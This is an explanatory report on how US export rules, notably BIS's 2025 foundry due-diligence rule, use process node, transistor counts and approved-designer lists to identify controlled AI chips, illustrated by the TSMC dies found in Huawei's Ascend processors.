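# How US export rules use transistor counts and approved-designer lists to identify AI chips at the foundry

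## How advanced chips are made and how US export controls reach them

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China's military and its AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these restrictions on 7 October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. Exporters need a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to many destinations, but generally don't need one for slower chips.

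Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea by foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry often has little more than the customer's word for what a design does. In January 2025, a few months after silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC was found in a Huawei processor, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), or the 2025 foundry rule. It requires foundries and the companies that package chips to presume that almost any advanced logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) is a controlled AI chip. The presumption can be rebutted by a vetted designer's statement of the chip's performance, or by a trusted packager's report that the transistor count is low enough. Both tests are proxies, which the rule uses because different companies design, make and package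 the chips.

### From the designer's layout to the finished package

Companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips and hire foundries to make them. The designer starts from a process design kit, a set of files describing what the foundry's manufacturing process can build. TSMC released version 0.9 of the kit for A14, its upcoming process, in November 2026. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, took this as a sign that the process is generally ready for design and production. Engineers use the kit to turn a circuit into a layout. The layout is a file, usually in GDS format, that gives the shape and position of every feature on every layer of the chip. At this stage the designer knows what an export official might ask: how many arithmetic units the chip has, how fast they will run, what else will go into the package, and who is supposed to buy it.

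The foundry uses the layout to build the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Its machines print a pattern with light (photolithography), etch material away, deposit new material, and repeat these steps for each layer. A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, from several dozen for the largest AI processors to many hundreds for small chips. Each copy is called a die once it is cut from the wafer.

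The foundry knows for certain which process node it uses to make a chip. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology that determines how densely transistors can be packed on the silicon. Names such as 16/14 nm and 5 nm were originally measurements but are now only labels, which is presumably why BIS defined the "16/14 nanometer node" by reference to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap rather than by a length. At about that generation, most foundries also changed the shape of the transistor. In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and the gate that switches it lies on top. In a non-planar transistor, the channel is a thin upright fin or, in the newest processes, a stack of sheets. The gate wraps around several sides of the channel, which gives it better control of the current when the transistor is very small.

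BIS uses both features to define which chips the presumption covers. An "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" is a logic chip at the 16/14 nm node or below, or one with non-planar transistors at any node. That was close to the leading edge around 2015. TSMC's A14 is a 1.4 nm-class process, so the definition now covers more than a decade of manufacturing, including many chips unrelated to training AI models.

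The foundry knows little about a chip beyond its process node and die size. It has the layout file, but BIS noted in the 2025 foundry rule that the foundry's contract with the customer may forbid analysing it. BIS also found it hard to assess a chip's performance from a design file. A layout consists of a great many geometric shapes, and someone would have to work out which of them form multipliers. They would still not know the clock speed at which the designer means to run those multipliers.

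The next step is packaging, which some foundries do themselves and others send to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), such as Amkor or ASE. The packager cuts the wafer, mounts one or more dies on a base that carries the electrical connections, seals the assembly and tests it. Many data-center AI chips contain several logic dies, and most have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor far faster than ordinary memory can. BIS controls HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package or stack, under a separate paragraph of the control-list entry that covers AI chips.

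So the packager can see how many dies go into the product and whether they include HBM, which the foundry may never learn. But the packager did not make the dies and depends on the foundry for information about how they were made. Testing may not reveal what the chip is for, because the designer commonly supplies the test program, which is meant to separate working parts from faulty ones. Only the designer has all the information about the product, and a designer that wants to evade the controls has a strong incentive to misdescribe it.

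### How US law applies to a factory in Taiwan

US export controls can apply when a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea sells chips to a customer in a third country, even if the foundry ships nothing to or from the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings certain foreign-made goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main body of US export-control law.

For the rule to apply, an advanced chip must first belong to a category the rule covers, the central one being entry 3A090 of the US control list. Second, the chip must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant meets this test if even one major component, such as a machine on the production line, derives from the specified US technology. BIS holds that nobody produces advanced-node chips without US technology, software and tools. If that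 is right, the second step excludes almost no producer of these chips.

The last step is the destination. In January 2025, BIS widened the rule from a limited set of countries to every destination, according to the law firm Covington. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule BIS issued on 19 November 2026 kept this worldwide reach.

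US rules apply to any shipment of an item subject to the EAR, but whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 nearly removed this distinction on paper for the most powerful AI chips, by requiring a licence to export them to any country, with exceptions for favoured ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

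Licence requirements now depend mostly on lists of countries, which BIS labels by letter and number. The ones that matter here are these:

- **D:5** holds the countries under a US arms embargo. China is among them, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong. Covington counted 23 countries in January 2025, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Macau is not on the list, but BIS treats it in the same way.
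- **D:1 and D:4** hold countries that raise other concerns, about national security and missile technology respectively. Advanced AI chips need a licence for these groups as well as for D:5.
- **A:1 and A:5** hold allies and partners, many of them members of international export-control arrangements. The 2025 foundry rule gives easier treatment to chip designers with headquarters there, and to those in Taiwan, which BIS names separately.

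Membership of the country groups changes. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026 under BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), and in July BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to A:5. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for five countries outside this scheme (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

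A company also needs a licence to receive these chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself operates. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in guidance of May 2026. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany therefore needs a licence, just as its parent would. This means a foundry has to check where its customer and the customer's ultimate parent are headquartered, as well as checking the chip.

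### The performance thresholds

The most powerful AI chips fall under paragraph a of entry 3A090, written 3A090.a. It covers graphics processors, neural processors, programmable logic chips, custom accelerators and other processors alike, and a chip can enter it in either of two ways:

- a total processing performance of 4800 or more; or
- a total processing performance of 1600 or more, together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

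Total processing performance (TPP) combines speed with numerical precision. Neural networks run mostly on one operation, the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). By industry convention this counts as two operations, and so the formula has a 2 in it:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the inputs)

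A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4800, exactly on the threshold. A datasheet would list its speed as 300 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers also has a TPP of 4800, so halving the precision and doubling the speed leaves the TPP unchanged.

Several conventions make it harder for designers to report a lower TPP. The formula uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, even if the chip runs slower in practice. It counts all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies. One convention favours designers whose processors gain speed by skipping zeros in the data, because the formula uses the lower speed without that shortcut.

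Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that have non-planar transistors. Without a density limit, a designer could stay under a TPP of 4800 by selling a smaller chip of the same quality, and a buyer could make up the lost performance by installing more of them. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023 after learning that chips outside the original limits were nearly as capable for training AI models. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 4800 stays out of 3A090.a only if its non-planar logic dies have a total area of more than about 810 square millimetres, which is close to the largest single die that standard lithography equipment can print.

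Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers fall outside 3A090.a if their TPP is below 4800, whatever their performance density. At 4800 or more, 3A090.a still covers them, but exporters may be able to use licence exceptions, some of which require advance notice to BIS. The following made-up chips show how the tests combine.

| TPP | Advanced logic area | Performance density | For data centers? | Result |
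|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4800 | 900 mm² | 5.33 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| 2400 | 400 mm² | 6.00 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| 2400 | 500 mm² | 4.80 | Yes | 3A090.b, a lower tier with its own licence rules |
| 2400 | 400 mm² | 6.00 | No | Outside both |
| 4800 | 900 mm² | 5.33 | No | 3A090.a, but licence exceptions may apply |

The second and fourth chips could be physically identical. They differ in the designer's purpose and the seller's marketing, which a foundry can't determine by inspecting the die.

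BIS has kept these thresholds since January 2025 but has changed many of the rules around them. In January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets certain conditions. These limits affect how BIS reviews an application, while the TPP threshold of 4800 still determines whether an exporter must apply. In April, BIS (2026) postponed a deadline for chip designers seeking a place on its approved list. The agency's summary of the November 2026 rule describes changes to remote access, destinations and the presumption, and mentions no new performance threshold.

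### Classifying a die before anyone has run it

Every threshold in 3A090.a describes a finished chip, but the foundry has to classify the chip before it is finished. The foundry can supply the die area and the node, and it depends on others for the rest of the calculation. For speed, BIS uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its sales literature, and a new design may have no sales literature when the wafers are ready to ship.

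Packaging can also change whether a product falls under 3A090.a. Suppose a foundry makes a die of 500 square millimetres with a TPP of 2500. Its performance density is 5, which keeps it out of 3A090.a. If a packager mounts two of these dies side by side, the density is still 5 but the TPP is 5000, so the product falls under 3A090.a. The foundry makes the same die in both cases, and it may not find out which product the die is for unless it does the packaging itself or hears from the company that does.

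The foreign direct product rule makes the uncertainty worse because the first step in applying it is to determine whether the chip falls under 3A090. A foundry that cannot classify a die may not know whether US law governs the sale, let alone whether it needs a licence. Yet a foundry that sends wafers from Taiwan to a packager in Malaysia has to classify the chips before the wafers leave, when none of the chips has been powered on.

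## Why BIS turned from stated performance to node and transistor count

Commenters raised this difficulty with BIS. One, responding to the October 2022 controls, pointed out that a manufacturer outside the United States now had to know whether a chip met the 3A090 thresholds and whether it would end up in China. Another expected some foreign firms to break the rules because they lacked the information to follow them. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the burden on foreign manufacturers had grown. The same rule gave foundries a test they could apply by counting transistors.

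### Red Flag 19 and the orders it missed

In US export-control guidance, a red flag is a circumstance that should make an exporter suspect a violation. One example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* contains BIS's numbered list of red flags and its instructions for exporters. An exporter that sees a red flag has to make inquiries. If the answers don't explain it, the exporter should drop the deal or take the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter that sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word, because it has "no affirmative duty" to verify it. But it may not deliberately avoid information, and BIS warns companies against having their sales staff discourage customers from discussing what a product is for.

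BIS added Red Flag 19 in October 2023 for chips that a foundry makes at an advanced-node plant for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The red flag arises if the foundry knows that the product will contain both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. These features describe a large data-center AI chip fairly well, since such a chip needs a lot of logic and very fast memory.

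BIS offered foundries two ways to count transistors. A foundry can multiply the transistor density of its process by the area of the die. The result may be far above the true number, so a foundry that gets less than 50 billion can be confident that the die is under the limit. For close cases, it can estimate the number from the layout by running standard design-verification software on the GDS file.

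A Chinese designer might order a die with 45 billion transistors and tell the foundry that its TPP is 1500, just below the lowest figure in 3A090. The die is under the transistor limit, so Red Flag 19 doesn't arise, and if nothing else about the order looks odd, the foundry may accept the stated TPP and ship. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds, so the customer's figure could be false. BIS acknowledged in the 2025 foundry rule that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on checking customers' claims for such orders. The limit was also public, so a dishonest designer knew how many transistors a die could have without attracting attention.

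The designer could also hire a packager to join two of these dies into a processor with 90 billion transistors. BIS told foundries to add up the dies in a package, but only those they had made and knew would share a package. The packager also adds the HBM. A foundry that ships bare wafers might therefore know of only one die under the limit and no HBM, although the finished product has two dies and several stacks of HBM.

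### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights reported finding a die made by TSMC in the Ascend 910B processor of an AI accelerator card from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* identifies the card as an Atlas 300T A2. Huawei is on the Entity List, the US register of companies for which exporters need special licences, and US rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since September 2020. A TSMC spokesperson told Taiwan News that the company stopped all shipments to Huawei in the middle of that month.

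Two people quoted in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025) said the die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining hardware. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), said in a letter to BIS that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, which obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024. Heise reports that both sides deny that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo.

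Estimates of the number of dies differ. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited its sources in putting the number at more than 2 million, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). A month later, press reports such as TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei AI* put it at nearly 3 million. Moolenaar's letter, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

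CSIS estimated that 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, which implies two dies in each. It also believed that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies in them, alongside components from Samsung and SK Hynix and an older generation of HBM. Each TSMC die therefore provided half the logic of a larger processor, whose memory came from other suppliers. If TSMC didn't know about the memory, Red Flag 19 would not have arisen, however many transistors the die had.

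TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the TechInsights finding. In November 2024 the Commerce Department instructed TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. TSMC could check the node itself, but it still had to judge which designs were suitable for AI.

The 2025 foundry rule followed two months later. Alexandra Alper of Reuters describes it as a response to the Sophgo revelations. BIS wrote in the rule that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical" and pointed to persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In a companion rule, it added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List.

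The Commerce Department also opened an investigation of TSMC's work for Sophgo, and Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $1 billion would be close to the maximum if SemiAnalysis's $500 million estimate is about right. A fine of that size would be rare. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) compares it with the $300 million that BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. That fine was little more than a quarter of the drives' value.

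In such cases the department usually sends the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and proposed penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond. The department had taken no formal action against TSMC as of the April 2025 reports. Moolenaar was still writing of a "potential $1 billion penalty" in August 2026, which suggests the case was unresolved. TSMC says it has always complied with the regulations and is cooperating with the investigation.

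### BIS's reasons for using node and transistor count

In the foundry rule, BIS reasoned that customers have an incentive to understate a chip's performance, so foundries and packagers should no longer classify a chip solely on the word of the end user or another party to the deal. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag* (Morales, 2026) reports that under the November 2026 rule, too, foundries can no longer assume a design's performance from the customer's specifications.

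The foundry cannot confirm the customer's performance figure from the design file it holds. Even where its contract allows it to analyze the file, it does not know the clock speed, and a small difference in speed can decide whether a chip is controlled.

Suppose an engineer examines a chip layout and finds 100,000 arithmetic units, each able to perform one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, they perform 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, which gives a TPP of 4800. At 1.4 gigahertz, the same layout has a TPP of 4480. With more work, the engineer could estimate the highest speed at which the circuit could run, but the designer decides how fast the product runs and what performance to advertise.

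BIS also worried that a foundry could classify a die correctly and still contribute to a controlled chip, because the die could later be packaged with others. The Ascend 910C, which contains two dies, suggests that this concern was justified.

BIS concluded that the controls would work better with "verifiable technical metrics", and it named node and transistor count. The foundry already knows which node it used, so a customer cannot mislead it by claiming that a 7 nm chip was made at 28 nm.

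The foundry can estimate the number of transistors on each die it makes, and the packager knows which dies went into the product. Together they can work out the product's total without asking the designer. Under the 2025 foundry rule, BIS generally accepts a total below 30 billion as rebutting the presumption if a trusted company attests to it.

Transistor count is related to performance because arithmetic units are made of transistors. A chip with too few transistors can't fit enough arithmetic units to reach the 3A090 thresholds at a realistic clock speed. BIS made a claim only about products under the limit, which it considers "very unlikely" to be advanced AI chips if an approved packager confirms the count. A product over the limit might be an AI chip or something else with a lot of transistors, and the foundry can't tell which from the count.

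The presumption in the 2025 foundry rule also requires the foundry to treat a chip as controlled until it has acceptable evidence that it isn't. Under the October 2023 guidance, an order that raised no red flag went ahead, even if nobody had checked the customer's figures. This change probably matters more than the lower transistor limit. Lowering the limit in Red Flag 19 to 30 billion would have caught more orders, but the foundry would still have had to know about the HBM and the other dies in the package.

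BIS also had practical reasons. In public comments, industry had asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip is below the thresholds, and BIS responded with what it called "objective, bright-line rules". Only a few foundries can make chips this advanced, but they work with far more designers and packagers, so a duty on the foundries covers most of the industry.

### Design inspection, product testing and customer vetting

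To make up for unreliable customers, BIS could instead have required foundries to inspect designs, required someone to test the finished chips, or relied on vetting the customers. The Sophgo order is a useful case for judging each of these options.

Contracts are probably the smaller obstacle to design inspection. BIS could make consent to inspection a condition of shipping, and customers who need advanced chips have few other foundries to choose from. Inspection would also catch some kinds of fraud that a transistor count misses. An AI accelerator contains large arrays of near-identical arithmetic units, and an engineer who found them in a supposed cryptocurrency-mining chip would have reason to doubt its stated purpose.

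Inspection might also reveal a reused design. BIS's current list of red flags includes a new customer requesting something designed for an earlier customer now on the Entity List. A foundry is more likely to notice this if it compares layouts and has the earlier design on file.

An inspector at TSMC might well have recognised Sophgo's die as part of an AI processor, but inspection would not have shown how fast the die would run, how many would go into each package or who would receive them. Sophgo could have said it was designing a slower AI chip for its own customers, with one die per package, and TSMC would again have had to decide whether to believe it. Inspection also takes skilled judgement on every design, whereas a foundry can quickly calculate transistor count by multiplying density by area.

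Testing the finished product gets closer to what 3A090 measures. The tester has the whole package, including every die and all the memory, and can run it. A competent tester would probably notice if the product had twice the declared number of dies.

Testing is a weak check because it comes so late. A foundry that sells bare wafers has no finished product to test, and the company that packages them may be working for the buyer the controls are meant to stop. In the Sophgo case, the finished processor would have had to be tested within Huawei's supply chain.

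A test also shows only how fast the chip ran on that occasion. The imaginary chip with 100,000 arithmetic units would test at a TPP of 3200 if the designer's test program held it to 1 gigahertz, and the buyer could raise the speed afterwards. To find the chip's maximum speed, the tester would need to know the design well, which raises the same problems as reading the design file. Independent examination is better at detecting diversion after it has happened. TechInsights identified the maker of the die from a card that was already in use, but by then Huawei may have had more than 2 million of the dies.

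Vetting addresses who the customer is and whom it may be working for, which neither inspection nor testing can determine. For example, BIS's guidance tells exporters to be suspicious if a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List. How well vetting would have worked on Sophgo depends on what kind of company it was. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS that Huawei had used an "intermediary shell entity". A careful check should expose a shell with no engineers or products of its own. But Moolenaar calls Sophgo a design firm as well as a front company, and a firm with a real business can pass most checks and still place an order on someone else's behalf.

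BIS had already tried listing companies by name. When it introduced Red Flag 19 in October 2023, it also added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips to the Entity List, but such a list doesn't cover front companies that nobody has identified yet. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that the listings, red flags and technical guidance together had "not fully ensured" that foundries could tell which chips were controlled.

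A list of trusted customers avoids that problem. But with only a list, a foundry would have to refuse every advanced chip from an unvetted designer, even a small chip that could not train an AI model. It would also have to accept whatever a vetted designer told it about any product.

The 2025 foundry rule combines vetting with physical measurements, and Sophgo could not have used either way of rebutting the rule's presumption for bare dies on their way to Huawei. It could not have qualified as a trusted designer because it was based in China, and dies that left TSMC unpackaged would have needed an attestation from an approved packager. TSMC would have had to treat the dies as data-center AI chips even if it believed everything Sophgo said about them.

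## How the presumption works and what legal force it has had

BIS wrote the presumption into Note 1 to 3A090.a, about a page of text beneath the performance thresholds in the US control list. An export compliance officer at a foundry could work through the January 2025 version as a series of questions:

1. Is the exporter a foundry or a packager? If it is neither, the presumption doesn't apply.
2. Is the item an applicable advanced logic chip (16/14 nm or below, or non-planar)? If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
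3. Has an approved or authorized designer supplied performance figures that put the chip outside 3A090.a?
4. Did the foundry package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and does it attest that the transistor count is below the limit?
5. Did an approved packager package the chip, and does that packager attest that the transistor count is below the limit?

A yes to any of the last three questions rebuts the presumption. Otherwise, the exporter must treat the chip as a data-center AI chip under 3A090.a.

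### Which shipments the presumption covers

The presumption applies when a foundry or packager wants to export, reexport or transfer a chip. In US export law, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A Taiwanese foundry therefore has to consider the presumption when it ships to a designer in Japan, and may have to when it delivers wafers to another company in Taiwan.

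The definition of an applicable advanced logic chip has no minimum size or speed, so a small 7 nm controller starts out under the same presumption as a large AI accelerator. The definition excludes memory chips and logic chips with planar transistors at older nodes such as 28 nm.

The presumption does not apply to designers, distributors or computer makers, who classify a chip by its actual performance. A foundry might therefore need a licence to send a networking chip to its designer because no eligible party has vouched for it, even though the designer can then resell the same chip as an uncontrolled product. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to matter mainly when a foundry ships to a designer or packager. It also did not apply the presumption to items under certain other control-list entries, such as 4A090, which covers computers containing controlled AI chips.

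### How a foundry or packager can rebut it

An approved designer is one that BIS has vetted and listed by name. An authorized designer qualifies only for a limited time. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country, have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Either kind of designer can rebut the presumption with a datasheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density.

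For a designer's approved status to clear a chip, Note 1 also requires the figures to indicate that the chip is outside 3A090.a, although BIS wrote at one point in its introduction to the rule as though the status were enough. Nvidia is an approved designer, but an accurate datasheet for one of its leading data-center processors would confirm the presumption. Chips cleared this way have no transistor limit, so an approved designer can vouch for a very large chip if it is slow enough.

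This test is awkward for some gaming chips. Their performance figures meet the 3A090.a thresholds, and they fall outside 3A090.a only because they weren't designed or marketed for data centers. BIS asked designers to attest to the two performance figures but didn't mention purpose. The attestation has to show that 3A090.a doesn't apply, so a datasheet that identifies the chip as a gaming product would presumably be enough, but BIS could have made this clearer.

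A foundry or packager can also rebut the presumption with a count of the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. A foundry may attest to the count if it packages the chip itself at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS reasoned that such a foundry would know what was in the final product without relying on the customer. Otherwise, an approved packager must package the chip and attest to the count. BIS does not separately restrict where the approved packager does the work, so in this case it relies on having vetted the company.

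The limit depends on when the shipment takes place and whether the package contains HBM. BIS set these figures in January 2025:

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

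BIS seems to have overlooked 2028. It allowed 35 billion transistors for shipments "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later, but gave no higher figure for 2028. It probably meant the 35 billion limit to cover both 2027 and 2028. Under the rule as written, a foundry could ship a 33-billion-transistor chip without HBM in December 2027 but not in January 2028.

Both counts must come from a company that packages the chip. If a foundry sells bare wafers to a designer that hires an unlisted packager, the foundry can't use either count, however small the chip is, and needs an attestation from an approved or authorized designer instead. 이 (2026) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times that the counts mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

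In paragraph d of the note, BIS bars foundries and packagers from relying on customers' statements to classify a chip, except in the ways described above. Even a datasheet and a full set of test results from Sophgo would not have rebutted the presumption, though TSMC could have used them to support a licence application.

### What happens after the test

A foundry that cannot rebut the presumption must comply with every licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. It can still ask BIS for a licence and explain what the chip is. An unrebutted presumption is not a ban or a finding that the chip is an AI chip. BIS evidently expected few such requests, because it estimated that the whole rule would add only about 375 licence applications a year.

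The foundry must also presume that the chip is for data centers, so it can't use the customer's description to claim the easier treatment that BIS gives to other chips.

In the same rule, BIS restricted the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which lets companies ship controlled chips to private firms for development, production or storage, provided that neither the recipient nor its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. For 3A090.a chips, BIS limited the exception to chips from approved or authorized designers. TSMC could therefore use it to send Nvidia's dies to an eligible packager even though they are AI chips, but would need a licence to send an unvetted designer's dies, even if they were for something harmless.

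Rebutting the presumption does not change the performance thresholds or make it lawful to ship a chip that meets them. Suppose an approved packager attests that a product has 28 billion transistors, and the foundry then sees a sales brochure that lists the product's TPP as 5000. The product falls under 3A090.a, and the foundry needs whatever licence that requires.

Other controls still apply to a chip outside 3A090.a. It may fall into the lower tier, 3A090.b, or its buyer may be on the Entity List. BIS also expects foundries to keep checking approved and authorized designers, so a foundry can't ignore signs that a designer's attestation is false.

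### The wrong word in paragraph d

Paragraph d contains a drafting error that, read literally, reverses the transistor test. BIS meant to end the note by describing the chips that a foundry must still presume to be controlled. In the introduction to the rule, it described these as chips going into a package with a transistor count "exceeding" the limit or one that no eligible company can confirm, but in paragraph d it wrote "below 30 billion transistors".

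If an approved company packages a phone processor with 12 billion transistors and attests to the count, the attestation rebuts the presumption under paragraph c. But under the literal wording of paragraph d, the foundry must presume that the same processor is a data-center AI chip because its count is below 30 billion, unless an approved designer has vouched for it. Paragraph d would not cover a package with a confirmed count of 80 billion, although the opening sentence of the note still would.

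The mistake probably came from copying text from the paragraphs on rebuttal. Paragraph d repeats their wording about final packages, HBM and future limits almost exactly, and that wording doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence around it.

Nobody is likely to follow the literal reading, since it would make both transistor counts useless as rebuttals. Paragraph d itself begins by accepting the three ways to rebut the presumption, and the introduction also says that foundries could ship without a licence if the count was below 30 billion. But the introduction is only evidence of what BIS meant, and companies have to comply with the regulation itself.

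The nearby text has two smaller errors. Paragraph d mentions attestations only from approved designers, although paragraph a also allows them from authorized designers. Paragraph a cites the wrong part of the regulations for the list of approved designers.

BIS has had several chances to fix paragraph d. It reprinted the whole note in a February 2025 correction but left "below" in place. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only the dates in the paragraph on designers, so the fault was still there in April 2026. BIS amended the presumption again in November 2026. In its summary of that rule, it described the change as a reduction in the ways to rebut the presumption and did not mention a correction to paragraph d.

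### The licence requirement behind the presumption

The presumption determines how a foundry classifies a chip, while section 742.6 of the regulations determines whether the foundry then needs a licence. In January 2025, BIS rewrote that section in the AI Diffusion Rule to require a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. BIS published the 2025 foundry rule a day later and relied on the new requirement, so a foundry that couldn't rebut the presumption needed a licence even for a shipment to Japan or within Taiwan, unless an exception applied.

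The foundry rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. BIS let shipments already on their way by that date finish under the old rules until 3 March. It also exempted items it had cleared during the previous year after individually notifying a company that it needed a licence. This presumably spared some designs a second review, since Commerce had restricted TSMC's sales directly in November 2024.

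The rule's table of licence requirements also contained an error. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written that the worldwide requirement applied to the entire entry "except 3A090.a", which left out the chips the rule was about. A foundry that read only the table might have concluded that its most sensitive chips needed no licence. BIS corrected the table in February 2025 and noted that section 742.6 already had the right wording.

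In the same correction, BIS explained that the licence requirement for chips subject to the presumption had been worldwide since 31 January, while the existing requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries still applied to other shipments of 3A090.a chips. A foundry and a distributor could therefore face different licence requirements for the same destination, and the foundry's stricter treatment depended on a provision from the AI Diffusion Rule.

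In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the foundry rule and Note 1 in place. A foundry still had to presume that an unvetted designer's advanced chip was controlled, but it was no longer clear that the presumption led to a licence requirement outside the countries of greatest concern.

In March 2025, a foundry would have needed a licence to ship bare 7 nm dies to a small Singapore company without approved status, whether or not the foundry suspected anything. After the May announcement, the foundry could still classify the dies as 3A090.a chips and then argue that BIS had stopped enforcing the only requirement that applied to Singapore. If the company secretly belonged to a Chinese group, the foundry would still have needed a licence, according to BIS, but it would have had to discover the parent.

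### The 2026 dispute over a gap

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear for a time whether even the license requirement based on a buyer's parent company still applied. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023 in section 744.23, a control on end users, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

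The question became public in spring 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began circulating in Washington on 29 May. Its author alleged that Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips was no longer restricted. On Sunday 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance confirming that the parentage requirement still applied. The bureau reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not cover it.

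Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials disagreed in the following days about whether the administration had accidentally left a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article says the gap may have lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only a little over 12 months after the May 2025 announcement.

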